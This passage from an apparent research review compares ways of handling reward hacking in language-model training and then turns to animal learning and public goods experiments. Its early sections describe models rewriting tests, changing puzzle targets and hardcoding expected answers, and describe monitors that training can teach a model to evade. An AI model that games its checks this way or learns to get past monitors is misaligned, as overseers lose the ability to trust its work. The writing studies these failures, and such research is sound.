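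The probe that performed well in 2025 was trained on examples of the cheats it was meant to catch. The standard probe in the follow-up was trained on general examples of deception, which is closer to the situation of a developer who does not know how the model will cheat. When the team trained a probe on cheats from the task itself, the probe again suppressed cheating, so the earlier result probably depended on knowing the violation in advance.

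The follow-up also compared three methods: screening, a fixed penalty, and a penalty that grew with the monitor's suspicion score. Stronger signals suppressed more cheating but also put more pressure on the model to change in ways that made the monitor less accurate. Screening with a probe prevented such shifts in the model's internal activity, although in some runs the model still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with a judge had no such benefit. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening when the monitor is a probe, and using a larger, more capable model when it is a judge.

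They also tried this advice on two other tasks, and with more sensitive monitors and easier problems. In the first task, the model answered patients' medical questions and got half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. An ordinary probe penalty did not reduce this agreement. The improved version, which used screening, cut it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model that never got the half credit.

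In the second task, the model wrote short biographies and got double credit for detail, so it learned to invent facts. Screening with the improved probe reduced the problem by only 9 points, while penalties from a more capable judge reduced it by 86 points. The probe caught only about 30% of the responses with invented facts as the model was learning to produce them. The choice between penalising and discarding mattered much less here than whether the monitor could detect invented facts.

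### Scoring a cheat below an honest failure

Li and colleagues reused the LeetCode loophole to test how low a caught cheat should score. They started with a model that already cheated in 24% of its responses and trained it for 40 more steps. In one comparison, they checked every passing response against the real tests, so no cheat went unnoticed.

When a caught cheating attempt scored 0.5, the same as an honest failure, the cheating rate over the last ten steps was 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs. When it scored −2.5, the value the formula 2b − a gives here, successful cheating disappeared in all three. The lower score also nearly eliminated cases where the model replaced the tests but still solved the problem, even though these cases never triggered the penalty.

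The size of the penalty seemed to matter less than whether cheats scored below failures. In another run, a score of −0.25 also suppressed cheating. This fits the earlier point that GRPO's normalisation removes much of the effect of a larger penalty.

Thorough checks can use a lot of resources, so Li and colleagues also tried checking only a third of the passing responses. They got the best results by starting with the groups that had the fewest passes. In a group of 16, a missed cheat gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is the only response that passes, but only +0.58 if 12 responses pass. Catching a cheat that is the only pass therefore removes much more encouragement to cheat.

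With this order and a score of −2.5 for caught cheats, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps. When the same share of checks went to random groups, 36–52% of responses were still cheats at the end. But choosing groups by their number of passes did not help when caught cheats scored the same as failures. Checking the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left 46% cheating, compared with 42% for eight random groups.

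These results come from small models and short runs with an extremely reliable check. If the check missed some kinds of violation, a score of −2.5 for caught violations would strongly push the model towards the kinds it missed.

### Cheating learned from a few examples

The LeetCode model discovered its loophole during reinforcement learning. A model can also pick up cheating earlier, from examples that another model wrote. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. Instead of filling in a correct expression, it can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

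The puzzle makes cheating easy to measure because a program can check the arithmetic exactly. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then took the kind of step many developers take before reinforcement learning, collecting about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and keeping the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find an answer. The filter did not remove these solutions because they had also passed.

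At first, fine-tuning on these examples barely changed how often models cheated. But once reinforcement learning began, some models that had previously stayed honest came to cheat most of the time. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. Other models did not change this way, including Llama 3.1 8B, which almost never cheated.

To check that the cheating examples were responsible, the researchers removed them and repeated the same training on Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating then stayed near zero, even though the loophole was still open. In another experiment, they kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats between 5% and 20%. Three smaller models generally began cheating sooner when the share was higher.

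The habit also spread to other tasks. The researchers tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. The model had cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval it wrote the expected answers into its code, so it seems to have learned something broader than one trick. A language model counted the cheats, and its agreement with human judges was good but not perfect.

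### A penalty that still leaves cheating ahead of failure

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B after it had learned from the examples that included cheats. One was a penalty, p, of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, which they subtracted from the score of a cheat:

- a correct solution scores 1,
- a cheat scores 1 − p, and
- an honest failure scores 0.

All three penalties brought cheating on the puzzles below 20%, with larger ones working better, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles. Increasing the penalty also reduced a kind of cheating that was never directly punished, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. The 15% on HumanEval is still five times the original rate.

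Even the largest penalty left a cheat with 0.25 points, more than an honest failure earned. The earlier group of eight, with two honest successes, four failures and two caught cheats, is an example.

| Penalty | Score of a cheat | Honest success | Honest failure | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | +1.68 | −0.76 | −0.15 |

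With the two smaller penalties, training still makes cheating more likely in this group, even though the monitor catches every cheat. A cheat gets a negative advantage only if its score is below the success rate of the honest responses in its group. Here that rate is two out of six, or 33%, so a score of 0.25 is low enough but 0.5 is too high.

The penalties probably worked because Qwen2.5-7B could solve most of the puzzles. With clean examples, it reached a true success rate of about 78%. When honest attempts succeed that often, even a cheat that scores 0.75 is slightly below the average score. But on the puzzles the model could not solve, a cheat still got the best score available, which may explain some of the remaining cheating.

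*hacktrace* (2026) found the same weakness in another coding experiment. With a small penalty, a cheat that passed the tests still earned at least 0.56 points, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt, so cheating was the best option on any problem where no honest solution could pass the visible tests. With the hacktrace detector, honest solutions that also passed hidden tests made up 16–17% of attempts when the penalty weight was 2 or more, but 6% when it was 0.5.

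A developer can avoid this problem by scoring a caught cheat below an honest failure. Li and colleagues did this on the same puzzles with a different model, Qwen2.5-3B. By the end of their main runs, less than 1% of responses were cheats. The models and training set-ups differed from those used with the penalties of 0.25 to 0.75, so this is not a controlled comparison.

### Removing cheats before training

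Filtering the example solutions worked best of the remedies Khalifa and colleagues tried. Cheating never took hold, and the true success rate was about 78%, the highest they recorded. Filtering requires an exact check of correctness, but the developer has to run it only once, on a fixed set of examples. A penalty needs a monitor throughout training, although on these puzzles a simple comparison of the files before and after was enough to detect cheating.

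But filtering can only remove a habit that the examples would have taught. Two of the eight models learned to cheat without seeing any examples, and the LeetCode model started with a cheating rate close to zero. A developer who filters the examples and then trains with an open loophole still needs a way to handle cheating that the model discovers by itself.

### Permitting the violation

In inoculation prompting, the training prompt permits cheating and the model keeps its full reward when it cheats. The developer relies on the model to stop cheating once the permission is removed. The method needs no monitor, which makes it attractive when violations are hard to detect.

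Khalifa and colleagues told two models exactly how to rewrite the test for Countdown puzzles so that it would always pass. Both models cheated almost every time with this instruction but hardly at all without it, so the method worked well at preventing uninstructed cheating. However, Qwen2.5-7B's ability to solve puzzles honestly dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

*Steering RL Training* got much less consistent results when it tried several instructions on the LeetCode task. Some only told the model to focus on passing the tests or to look for loopholes, while others also described the loophole in detail. In some runs the trained model rarely cheated once the instruction was removed, but in others it cheated almost all the time. The instruction that best prevented this cheating told the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also harmed the model's coding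 the most.

One likely reason for the difference is how precisely the instruction described the cheat. An instruction to pass the tests also describes honest work well. A model that discovers cheating under such an instruction has little reason to connect the cheating with it, and may keep cheating after the instruction is gone. The Countdown instruction, by contrast, named the function to replace and explained what to replace it with.

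Group scoring may also explain why precise instructions gave good protection but harmed performance. A precise instruction may make the model cheat in every response to a puzzle. All the scores are then equal and training has no effect, so the model becomes no more inclined to cheat but also no better at solving puzzles. With a vaguer instruction, only some responses are cheats, so training can reward them over honest failures and strengthen the habit of cheating.

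Neither experiment tested these explanations directly. The experiments also used different models and tasks, and the LeetCode results came from only three runs per instruction. To test the explanations, a researcher could give the same model instructions of varying precision and measure how often it cheats under each one at the very start of training.

Forbidding the cheat did not work well either. During training, Khalifa and colleagues added an instruction not to modify the test. Cheating fell faster than with penalties, but so did honest success. A mild version of the instruction left the true success rate near 40%, and a stricter one reduced it to zero.

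Inoculation is also meant to keep cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour. Neither experiment measured this effect, but *Steering RL Training* cites work at Anthropic that found it. A developer might accept some cheating to get this benefit, although the permitted behaviour may return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction.

### Penalties that change during training

These remedies all assume that the developer knows what to look for, but for tasks such as counselling or fiction, nobody can list every fault in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Dynalize that writes new penalties as faults appear.

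The main score comes from a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. Dynalize adds penalties to it in a loop:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour.
2. It can then add one new penalty, with a written description of the pattern.
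3. A smaller model checks every response against the current list, and training subtracts 0.5 points for each penalty that applies.
4. The system retires a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. They measured quality with benchmarks not used in training. The table shows the best score during training and the average over the last quarter of training.

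| Task | Reward model only: best | Reward model only: end | With Dynalize: best | With Dynalize: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Short stories | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward kept rising while quality eventually fell. The penalties slowed that decline and raised the best score, so stopping the ordinary training early would not have matched them. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the result. But the advantage remained when a different model, Kimi K3, did the grading, with end scores of 4.05 with the penalties and 3.59 without them.

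The faults were often harmless in a single response but tiresome in thousands. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, the share of replies starting with "Okay" also grew until the list included a penalty for it. The penalties already on the list had not prevented this.

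An alternative is to repair the reward model. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs to its training data, each contrasting a good response with one that showed a known fault. When they trained the counselling model again, quality still rose and then fell, and the model mostly exploited different faults. This supports looking for new faults throughout training, as the Qwen team did when it updated its monitor for coding shortcuts.

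Dynalize needs changes before a developer could use it to enforce a rule. It reacts only after a pattern shows up in several responses, which is acceptable for a repeated word but not for a serious violation. It could also retire a penalty while the model is still breaking the rule, because if a model breaks a rule in 1% of its responses, a sample of 32 has about a 72% chance of containing no violation. A developer could keep permanent penalties for known rules and let the system add and retire only the others.

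Long lists of penalties can also lead a model to write only titles and links, as Krishnan and Evans found. Dynalize limits this risk by adding at most one penalty at a time, but its list still tended to grow because common faults became rarer without disappearing.

### What each option needs and risks

| Option | What it needs | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Score the violation like an honest failure | A monitor that catches nearly all violations | Training does not discourage cheating on tasks the model cannot solve, and missed violations can outweigh caught ones |
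| Score the violation below an honest failure | A monitor with few false alarms and no obvious blind spots | False alarms discourage honest work, and the model may learn to get past the monitor |
| Discard the violation | A monitor, and enough unflagged responses to train on | Related habits keep growing, and a few missed violations can dominate training |
| Permit the violation during training | An instruction that describes it precisely, but no monitor | Results vary between runs, and the model may learn less about the task |
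| Remove violations from the example data | An accurate check of a fixed set of examples, run once | The model can still discover the violation during reinforcement learning |
| Revise the penalties during training | A capable model to find new faults, and a judge to check every response | Faults spread before the system notices them, and it may retire a penalty too soon |

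## How long rewarded and punished behaviour lasts in animals and human learners

Most of the experiments on language models measured behaviour during training or soon after it. Psychologists have spent much longer studying, mostly in rats, what happens once rewards and punishments stop. A language model's weights are usually fixed in use, so the nearest equivalent to stopping them is further training without the original reward or penalty.

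### Does punishment only suppress behaviour for a while?

Several early psychologists concluded that punishment suppresses a behaviour without weakening it. Solomon's *Punishment* (1964) describes a 1938 experiment in which Skinner stopped rewarding rats with food for pressing a lever and slapped their paws when they pressed it. The rats pressed less at first but made up for it later, so the slaps did not change the total number of presses before they gave up.

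Estes found something similar with electric shocks in 1944 and described the work again in *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967). Estes taught rats to press a bar for food, then stopped the food and shocked some of the rats for every press during a 40-minute session. On each of the next four days, the rats spent an hour with the bar and received neither food nor shocks. The punished rats pressed much less during the shock session but recovered afterwards. Those with one hour of earlier practice returned to the level of the unpunished rats, and those with five hours exceeded it. But the unpunished rats had practised for only one hour, which may explain why the five-hour group pressed more.

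Estes proposed that the rats had learned to fear the bar and the box, and that this fear interrupted whatever they were doing. To test this, Estes punished rats for ten minutes, then put some of them back in the box for two hours with the bar removed. These rats later recovered their normal pressing much faster than rats that had stayed out of the box, presumably because they had stopped fearing the box.

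Nathan Azrin and William Holz offered a different explanation in a 1966 review, which Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) revisit in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*. Estes's rats got shocks only after the food had stopped, so a shock was also a sign that pressing no longer produced food. When the shocks ended, that sign disappeared, and the rats had a reason to try the bar again. Solomon cites an earlier experiment by Holz and Azrin which shows that shocks can work as signs. The animals had become used to getting shocks along with their food, and after the food stopped, shocks made them keep responding for longer.

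On either explanation, the recovery came partly from how Estes arranged the experiment, so it does not show that punishment's effects are always temporary. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, adds that a single reward also has only a temporary effect, and cites Azrin and Holz's review as evidence that severe or prolonged punishment can have lasting effects.

### What makes suppression last

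How long punishment suppresses behaviour depends heavily on its strength. Solomon describes the effects of raising a shock from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The weakest shocks only alert the animal and can make it respond more. Somewhat stronger shocks suppress the behaviour, but it recovers completely when they stop. Even stronger shocks leave some lasting suppression, and the strongest end the behaviour with no visible recovery. An experimenter could therefore get almost any result by choosing the strength of the shock.

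*Punishment Inhibits an Instrumental Response in Hooded Rats* (Storms, Boroczi and Broen, 1962) describes one case in which the effect of punishment lasted. The punished rats stopped pressing a bar for food and had not resumed two weeks later. When the experimenters withheld food for up to 71 hours to make them hungrier, only one of four rats started again.

This finding is hard to apply to language models, because GRPO's normalisation removes much of the effect of a larger penalty. The effects of timing may be more relevant. According to Solomon, a punishment works better the sooner it follows the behaviour, and better at full strength from the start than when it is increased gradually. The order of events also matters. Cats that were shocked while eating became afraid and could starve themselves, but cats that had learned that a shock meant food was available started eating within seconds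 of being shocked.

Punishment also has to depend on the behaviour to reduce it. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which some rats got shocks for pressing a lever and others got shocks at the same times whatever they did. Only the shocks that depended on pressing reduced it. In another experiment, rats had two levers and got shocks for pressing one of them. At first they froze in front of both, but in later sessions they froze less, avoided the punished lever and pressed the other one more.

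This may explain why fear seemed so important to Estes. His rats were punished for only 10 or 40 minutes, so they may not have had time to learn much beyond a general fear of the box, which faded once the shocks stopped.

Solomon argues that even a very mild punishment can have a lasting effect when the animal has another way to reach its goal. In a 1943 experiment, Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it. Once the rats had stopped, the experimenters opened another route to the food, and the rats never went back to the old one. Most of the experiments in which the effect of punishment wore off offered no alternative, so the animal had to risk a shock or go hungry.

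The alternative to a punished behaviour may be one the trainer does not want. In *Motivational Aspects of Escape from Punishment*, Azrin, Hake and colleagues (1965) let animals switch from a situation where they were punished to one where they were not. Stronger punishment made the animals respond less but leave more. A coding model that stops attempting hard bugs avoids penalties in a similar way.

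The reason alternatives help is less clear. Solomon suspected that animals learn a competing response, such as huddling in a corner, which keeps them from making the punished one. Dunham (1971) objected that nobody had direct evidence that such a response develops or that it suppresses the punished one. The practical advice does not depend on this theory, since Whiting and Mowrer's rats stayed off the old route whatever the reason.

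### Why occasional rewards can have longer effects

Rewarded behaviour also declines when the rewards stop, but how fast depends on the reward schedule. A rat that got food for every lever press usually stops pressing sooner than one that got food for only some presses, which psychologists call the partial reinforcement effect. Hilton (1967) described the effect as frequent and easy to replicate, although most of the evidence came from animals working for a reward.

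One explanation is that a learner used to occasional rewards takes longer to notice that they have stopped. If every press has produced food, a rat can notice the change after one failure. If half the presses have produced food, seven failures in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the rat needs about seven presses to be fairly sure the food has stopped. If only one press in ten has produced food, it needs about 44.

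That cannot be the whole explanation. *Punishment of appetitively reinforced instrumental behavior* reports an experiment in which two groups of 20 rats ran down an alley for food. Both groups had the same number of punished runs and the same number that ended with neither food nor punishment. But rewarded runs tended to come just after punishment in one group and just after an empty goal in the other. A third group got food every time.

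When the food stopped, the third group gave up soonest. The rats whose rewards had followed punishment kept going longest if the experimenters now punished them for running, and the rats whose rewards had followed unrewarded runs kept going longest if they were not punished. Both of these groups had met the same number of setbacks, so the difference must come from the order of setbacks and rewards. The rats seem to have learned to carry on after the kind of setback that had come before food.

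This result is a reason to reward good behaviour only sometimes once the animal has learned it. But it also means that occasionally punishing a bad behaviour that is still being rewarded could make it harder to suppress with punishment later. Neither effect is certain to occur in language models.

### When a learner never finds out that the threat has gone

Avoidance learning is the clearest evidence that the effects of punishment can last. In a typical experiment, a light comes on and a shock follows about ten seconds later, unless the animal jumps over a barrier. Once the animal jumps every time, it gets no more shocks. If the experimenter then disconnects the shock, the animal can't tell, because it was already avoiding the shock.

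*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that were first able to jump on the same trial that the shocks stopped. They still learned to jump, and did so increasingly quickly over the first 20 trials. They kept jumping to avoid the shock for many more trials before the habit wore off. After 270 trials, they stayed put past the time when the shock used to arrive.

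Avoidance sometimes fades sooner. Solomon compares dogs that learned to avoid a shock by crossing a two-sided box with dogs that learned to avoid it by lifting a paw. Many of the first group avoided the shock reliably after 5–15 trials, while the second group took roughly 200–600. The dogs that learned faster also kept avoiding for longer after the shocks stopped. Solomon thought reflex-like movements such as lifting a paw were harder to learn as a way of avoiding something.

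*Measuring maladaptive avoidance* gives two reasons why avoidance can outlast the threat. An animal that keeps avoiding has fewer chances to learn that the warning no longer signals a threat, so it stays afraid. Avoidance can also become a habit that continues after the fear has faded. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found that people also keep avoiding after their fear has declined, if avoiding has few drawbacks. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, discusses the further possibility that signs of safety become rewarding in themselves, in which case each successful escape would reinforce the next.

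Avoidance can fade, though. *Conditional Control of Instrumental Avoidance by Context Following Extinction* notes that avoidance is clearly open to extinction and can come back afterwards. Avoidance also does not always stop an animal from learning that it is safe, as in the experiment *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*. Blocking the escape route can speed up extinction, because the animal has to stay through the warning and learns that no shock follows.

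Estes's rats went back to pressing the bar, even though a rat that avoids shocks by staying off a bar could also fail to discover that the shocks have stopped. The difference is probably in how much the animal gives up by continuing to avoid the shock. A hungry rat that stays away from a food bar gives up its chance of a meal, so it has a reason to take the risk. An animal that jumps a barrier gives up very little. This would also explain why alternatives matter so much, because a rat with a second route to the food gives up little by staying off the first.

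Something similar could happen to a language model. If a developer drops the penalty for test edits but continues training, a model will learn that edits now score well if it still makes them occasionally, but not if it never does.

### Why old behaviour returns in a new place

An animal that has stopped a behaviour may not have forgotten it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes extinction as learning to hold back a response in a particular place. The original learning remains, and the response can return when the surroundings change, which psychologists call renewal.

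Experiments reviewed by Marchant and colleagues show that punished behaviour, like behaviour that is no longer rewarded, can resume when an animal returns to the place where it learned the behaviour. Researchers train rats to press a lever for alcohol or cocaine in one box. They then move the rats to a different box and suppress the pressing, either by stopping the drug or by leaving it available and giving a shock for some of the presses. When the rats return to the first box, they press again after either treatment, even though pressing no longer produces the drug.

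The behaviour may not return for long. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, lever pressing recovered only briefly when rats went back to the box where they had learned it, since they still got no food there. But even a brief return is serious if the behaviour can do harm the first time. Because of renewal, a trainer who tests an animal only where it was punished could also greatly overestimate how well the punishment worked.

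Some evidence suggests that punishment carries over to new places less well than reward does. Solomon describes rats that learned to run down an alley for food, then stopped completely because of shocks. In a similar alley, they started running again.

Solomon considered the comparison unfair, because the rats had practised a whole run towards the food but had never practised a long run away from the shock. Solomon proposed leaving the shock on until the rat had run all the way back to the start, and guessed that rewards and punishments would then carry over equally well. Until someone matches the amount of practice, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from punishment itself.

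### Rewards and losses in human skills

Experiments on people usually use money instead of food and shocks. They also measure skill, which isn't quite the same as following a rule, because a person may want to do well but lack the ability.

In *Interactive effects of incentive value and valence on the performance of discrete action sequences* (Adkins, Gary and Lee, 2021), 93 students practised three eight-key sequences with their left hands. One group could win money, another could lose it from an initial $30, and a third had no money at stake. For the first two groups, each sequence had its own stake of $5, $10 or $30. At the end, the researchers picked one practice attempt at random and paid or deducted the money for it. The students repeated the sequences the next day with nothing at stake.

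Students typed fastest on sequences that could win them $30, and they also slowed down most on those sequences by the next day. But on the second day they were still about 0.14 standard deviations faster on sequences with a $30 stake than on those with a $5 stake. They may have slowed down because they tried less hard once the money was gone, rather than because they lost skill. The size of a possible loss had no clear effect on how much speed they kept.

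Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) got a more favourable result for rewards in *The effects of reward and punishment on the performance of ping-pong ball bouncing*. They divided 48 beginners into three equal groups, who practised with their right hands on three consecutive days. One group earned points worth money, another lost them, and the third had no incentive. Before and after each day's practice, everyone took a test with each hand, with no points at stake. The table gives the average number of bounces in an attempt of up to 30 seconds.

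| | Reward | Penalty | No incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, day 1 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Practice, day 3 | 32.1 | 23.0 | 19.8 |
| Right-hand test before any practice | 11.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Right-hand test at the end of day 3 | 75.9 | 25.9 | 46.1 |
| Left-hand test at the end of day 3 | 35.2 | 12.0 | 17.3 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that penalties helped early learning and rewards helped later learning. By the end, the reward group was far ahead, even in tests without points and even when using the hand they had not practised with. The penalty group did worse than people who had no incentive.

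The points may explain some of this. Depending on the number of bounces, the reward group earned 5, 10, 15 or 20 points, and the penalty group lost 20, 10, 5 or 0. The steps between scores were the same in both groups except the lowest, where getting past ten bounces was worth 10 points to the penalty group but only 5 to the reward group. Most people were close to ten bounces on the first day, so the penalty group had twice as much to gain from a small improvement.

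On day 3, the reward group averaged 52 bounces in the test before practice, 32 during practice and 76 in the test afterwards. The group with no incentive showed a similar dip during practice, so practice and test scores may not be comparable. Nobody took a test more than a day after the last practice with points, so the experiment can't show whether the reward group's advantage lasted.

In a longer experiment, reported in *A Mobile Phone App for the Generation and Characterization of Motor Habits* (Banca, McNamee and colleagues, 2020), 29 people spent 30 days practising two sequences of finger movements on a phone. They got points every time they completed one sequence correctly, but only 37% of the time for the other, with the points doubled to compensate. From day 21, they got no points for either.

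People then made more errors and became slightly slower on both sequences. The reward schedule made no difference during ordinary practice, but in a harder test that required switching between the two sequences, accuracy fell clearly only for the sequence that had always earned points. This gives the partial reinforcement effect some support, but much less than the animal experiments do.

People largely kept the skill. In the last five blocks of practice, days after the points stopped, they completed 75% of sequences correctly, compared with 46% in the first five. They were also paid to take part and expected a test at the end of the month, so they still had reasons to try. No group continued to earn points after day 21, which makes it harder to be sure that removing them caused the errors.

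### What dog training adds

According to Solomon, house-training a dog by punishing it for urinating indoors works extremely well as long as the dog can urinate outdoors without punishment. The dog learns where the rule applies, so the dependence on context that weakens punishment in other experiments is useful here.

In some preliminary observations, experimenters in Solomon's laboratory also used a mild punishment, swatting puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat, and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies ate the pellets eagerly, but when horsemeat was the only food available, they refused it and starved to death.

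These puppies were both rewarded and punished, so we can't tell which was responsible. How long a behaviour lasts depends on the schedule, the surroundings and the available alternatives, as well as on whether the trainer uses rewards or penalties. A fair comparison of training methods would have to keep the first three the same. Researchers could give two groups of dogs the same rewards for obeying, punish mistakes in only one group, and test both groups in a new place weeks after the rewards and punishments had ended.

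Solomon reports a 1927 experiment, similar to the training half of this design, in which Warden and Aylesworth taught rats to choose between two options. Rats that got food for correct choices and shocks for wrong ones learned faster and chose more consistently than rats that got only food. But a correct choice always led to food, so these rats never had to choose between a shock and going hungry. The advantage might be smaller, or vanish once the shocks stopped, for an animal that could get food only by breaking the rule.

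## How people respond to fines and rewards, and what happens when they stop

Economists study incentives with public goods games, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. This is closer to following a rule than typing or bouncing a ball is, because contributing helps the group but costs the contributor, and everyone is able to do it, so a low contribution is a choice. Researchers can add a fine or a reward for some rounds, remove it, and see how much of the change in contributions remains.

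### A fine, approval and a reminder

Nakagawa, Lefebvre and Stenger (2022), in *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference*, ran such a game with 120 people in fixed groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, so a person who contributed c tokens earned

20 − c + 0.4 × (the group's total contribution).

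Contributing a token therefore cost a player 0.6 tokens and gave the other three players a total of 1.2. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed. But a player who kept everything while the other three contributed everything earned 44.

The groups played five rounds without any incentive, ten with one, and fifteen more without. There were three conditions, with 40 people in each:

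- **Punishment:** after seeing the contributions, players could remove up to 10 tokens from each of the others, paying 0.25 tokens for every token removed.
- **Approval:** players could give each other up to 10 points as a sign of approval. The points cost nothing and had no value.
- **Recommendation:** before each round, players saw a flashing message recommending that everyone contribute all 20 tokens.

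The table gives the average group contribution per round, out of a possible 80 tokens.

| | Before (rounds 1–5) | With the incentive (6–15) | After (16–30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 21.5 | 59.0 | 30.5 |
| Approval | 21.5 | 43.1 | 27.2 |
| Recommendation | 19.9 | 35.1 | 20.5 |

Punishment raised contributions the most. A player could gain at most 12 tokens by keeping everything, but the other three could take away up to 30. Punishment worked even on free-riders, who had been identified beforehand as planning to contribute almost nothing whatever the others did. They gave an average of 3.3 tokens before punishment was introduced and 14.6 with it, about as much as everyone else.

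Contributions dropped suddenly when the punishment ended, but they had further to fall than after approval or the recommendation. Groups kept about 24% of the increase after punishment, close to the 26% they kept after approval and well above the 4% after the recommendation. After the punishment ended, many players contributed either everything or nothing, and group totals varied more than twice as much as before it began.

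Nakagawa and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the recommendation had the most lasting effect. Their statistical model allows for contributions shrinking from round to round, so it partly compares the last rounds with how low contributions would otherwise have fallen. That comparison depends heavily on the model, because no group played all 30 rounds without an incentive. Free-riders still gave 5.0 tokens after the recommendation ended, up from 1.7 at the start, but that condition had only seven of them.

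The experiment also can't show whether punishment works better than reward, because the punishment took away money while the reward was only approval.

### Separating money from approval

An earlier experiment with the same game, Lefebvre and Stenger's (2020) *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, avoided this problem. It compared a control group that had no incentive with groups that had rewards or punishments, given either as money or as points that only expressed approval or disapproval. Each of the five conditions had 40 people, and the incentives lasted for the first 15 of 30 rounds. The table gives the average contribution per person, out of 20 tokens.

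| | With the incentive (rounds 1–15) | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–25 | Rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Money punishment | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Money reward | 12.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Disapproval | 12.9 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Approval | 15.1 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 5.0 |

When the incentives were monetary, people contributed more under punishment than under reward, both during the incentive and afterwards. When the incentives were approval and disapproval, people contributed more under approval.

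The paper is inconsistent about whether rewards or punishments have stronger lasting effects. According to its abstract, rewards have much stronger ones, but according to one of its listed results, money punishments do. The answer depends partly on the measure. People contributed more after money punishments ended than after money rewards ended, but they kept a slightly larger share of the increase after rewards (82%, against 76%, relative to the control group). That difference is too small to support the abstract's "much stronger".

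The lasting effects may not be real, because people may have treated the change of rules as the start of a new game. The control group contributed 9.9 tokens each in the first five rounds, before contributions shrank, and the other groups contributed between 7.5 and 11.2 in the first five rounds after the incentives ended. Lefebvre and Stenger acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

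They also found that people who received many rewards contributed more afterwards, while people who received many punishments contributed less. They suggest that the first group was returning a favour and the second was taking revenge or trying to win back its losses. But generous players tend to attract more rewards, so the first group may have contributed more simply because they were already generous.

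### What many experiments show together

Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 results from 76 papers on games of this kind. They measured each effect as the difference between cooperation with the incentive and without it, divided by the standard deviation.

| | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Played once | 0.32 | 0.16 |
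| Played repeatedly | 0.87 | 0.81 |

None of the differences between punishment and reward was statistically significant, and other features of the games mattered more. Among experiments with one common design, punishment had an effect size of 1.02 when people stayed in the same group and 0.37 when the groups changed every round. Incentives also worked better when people had to pay to give them. Balliet and colleagues suggest that paying to reward or punish somebody shows real concern for the group.

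The effects also seemed to vary by country. Rewards had an effect of 0.88 in the United States and 0.16 in the Netherlands. But all the Dutch reward experiments used games played once, while most of the American ones used repeated games, so the difference may have little to do with nationality. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of public goods games together and found that punishment worked best when players could also communicate consistently.

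Dartmouth's *For Cooperation That Lasts, Reward Beats Punishment* (2026) describes newer research which found that rewarding people who consistently cooperate sustains cooperation better than punishing people who don't. This may not conflict with the older results, since rewarding a record of cooperation is different from rewarding a single contribution.

Balliet and colleagues compared cooperation with and without incentives, but not before and after the incentives ended. Their "long-term" results come from games with more rounds, so the similar effects of reward and punishment don't show that those effects last equally well once the incentives stop.

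### When a fine becomes a price

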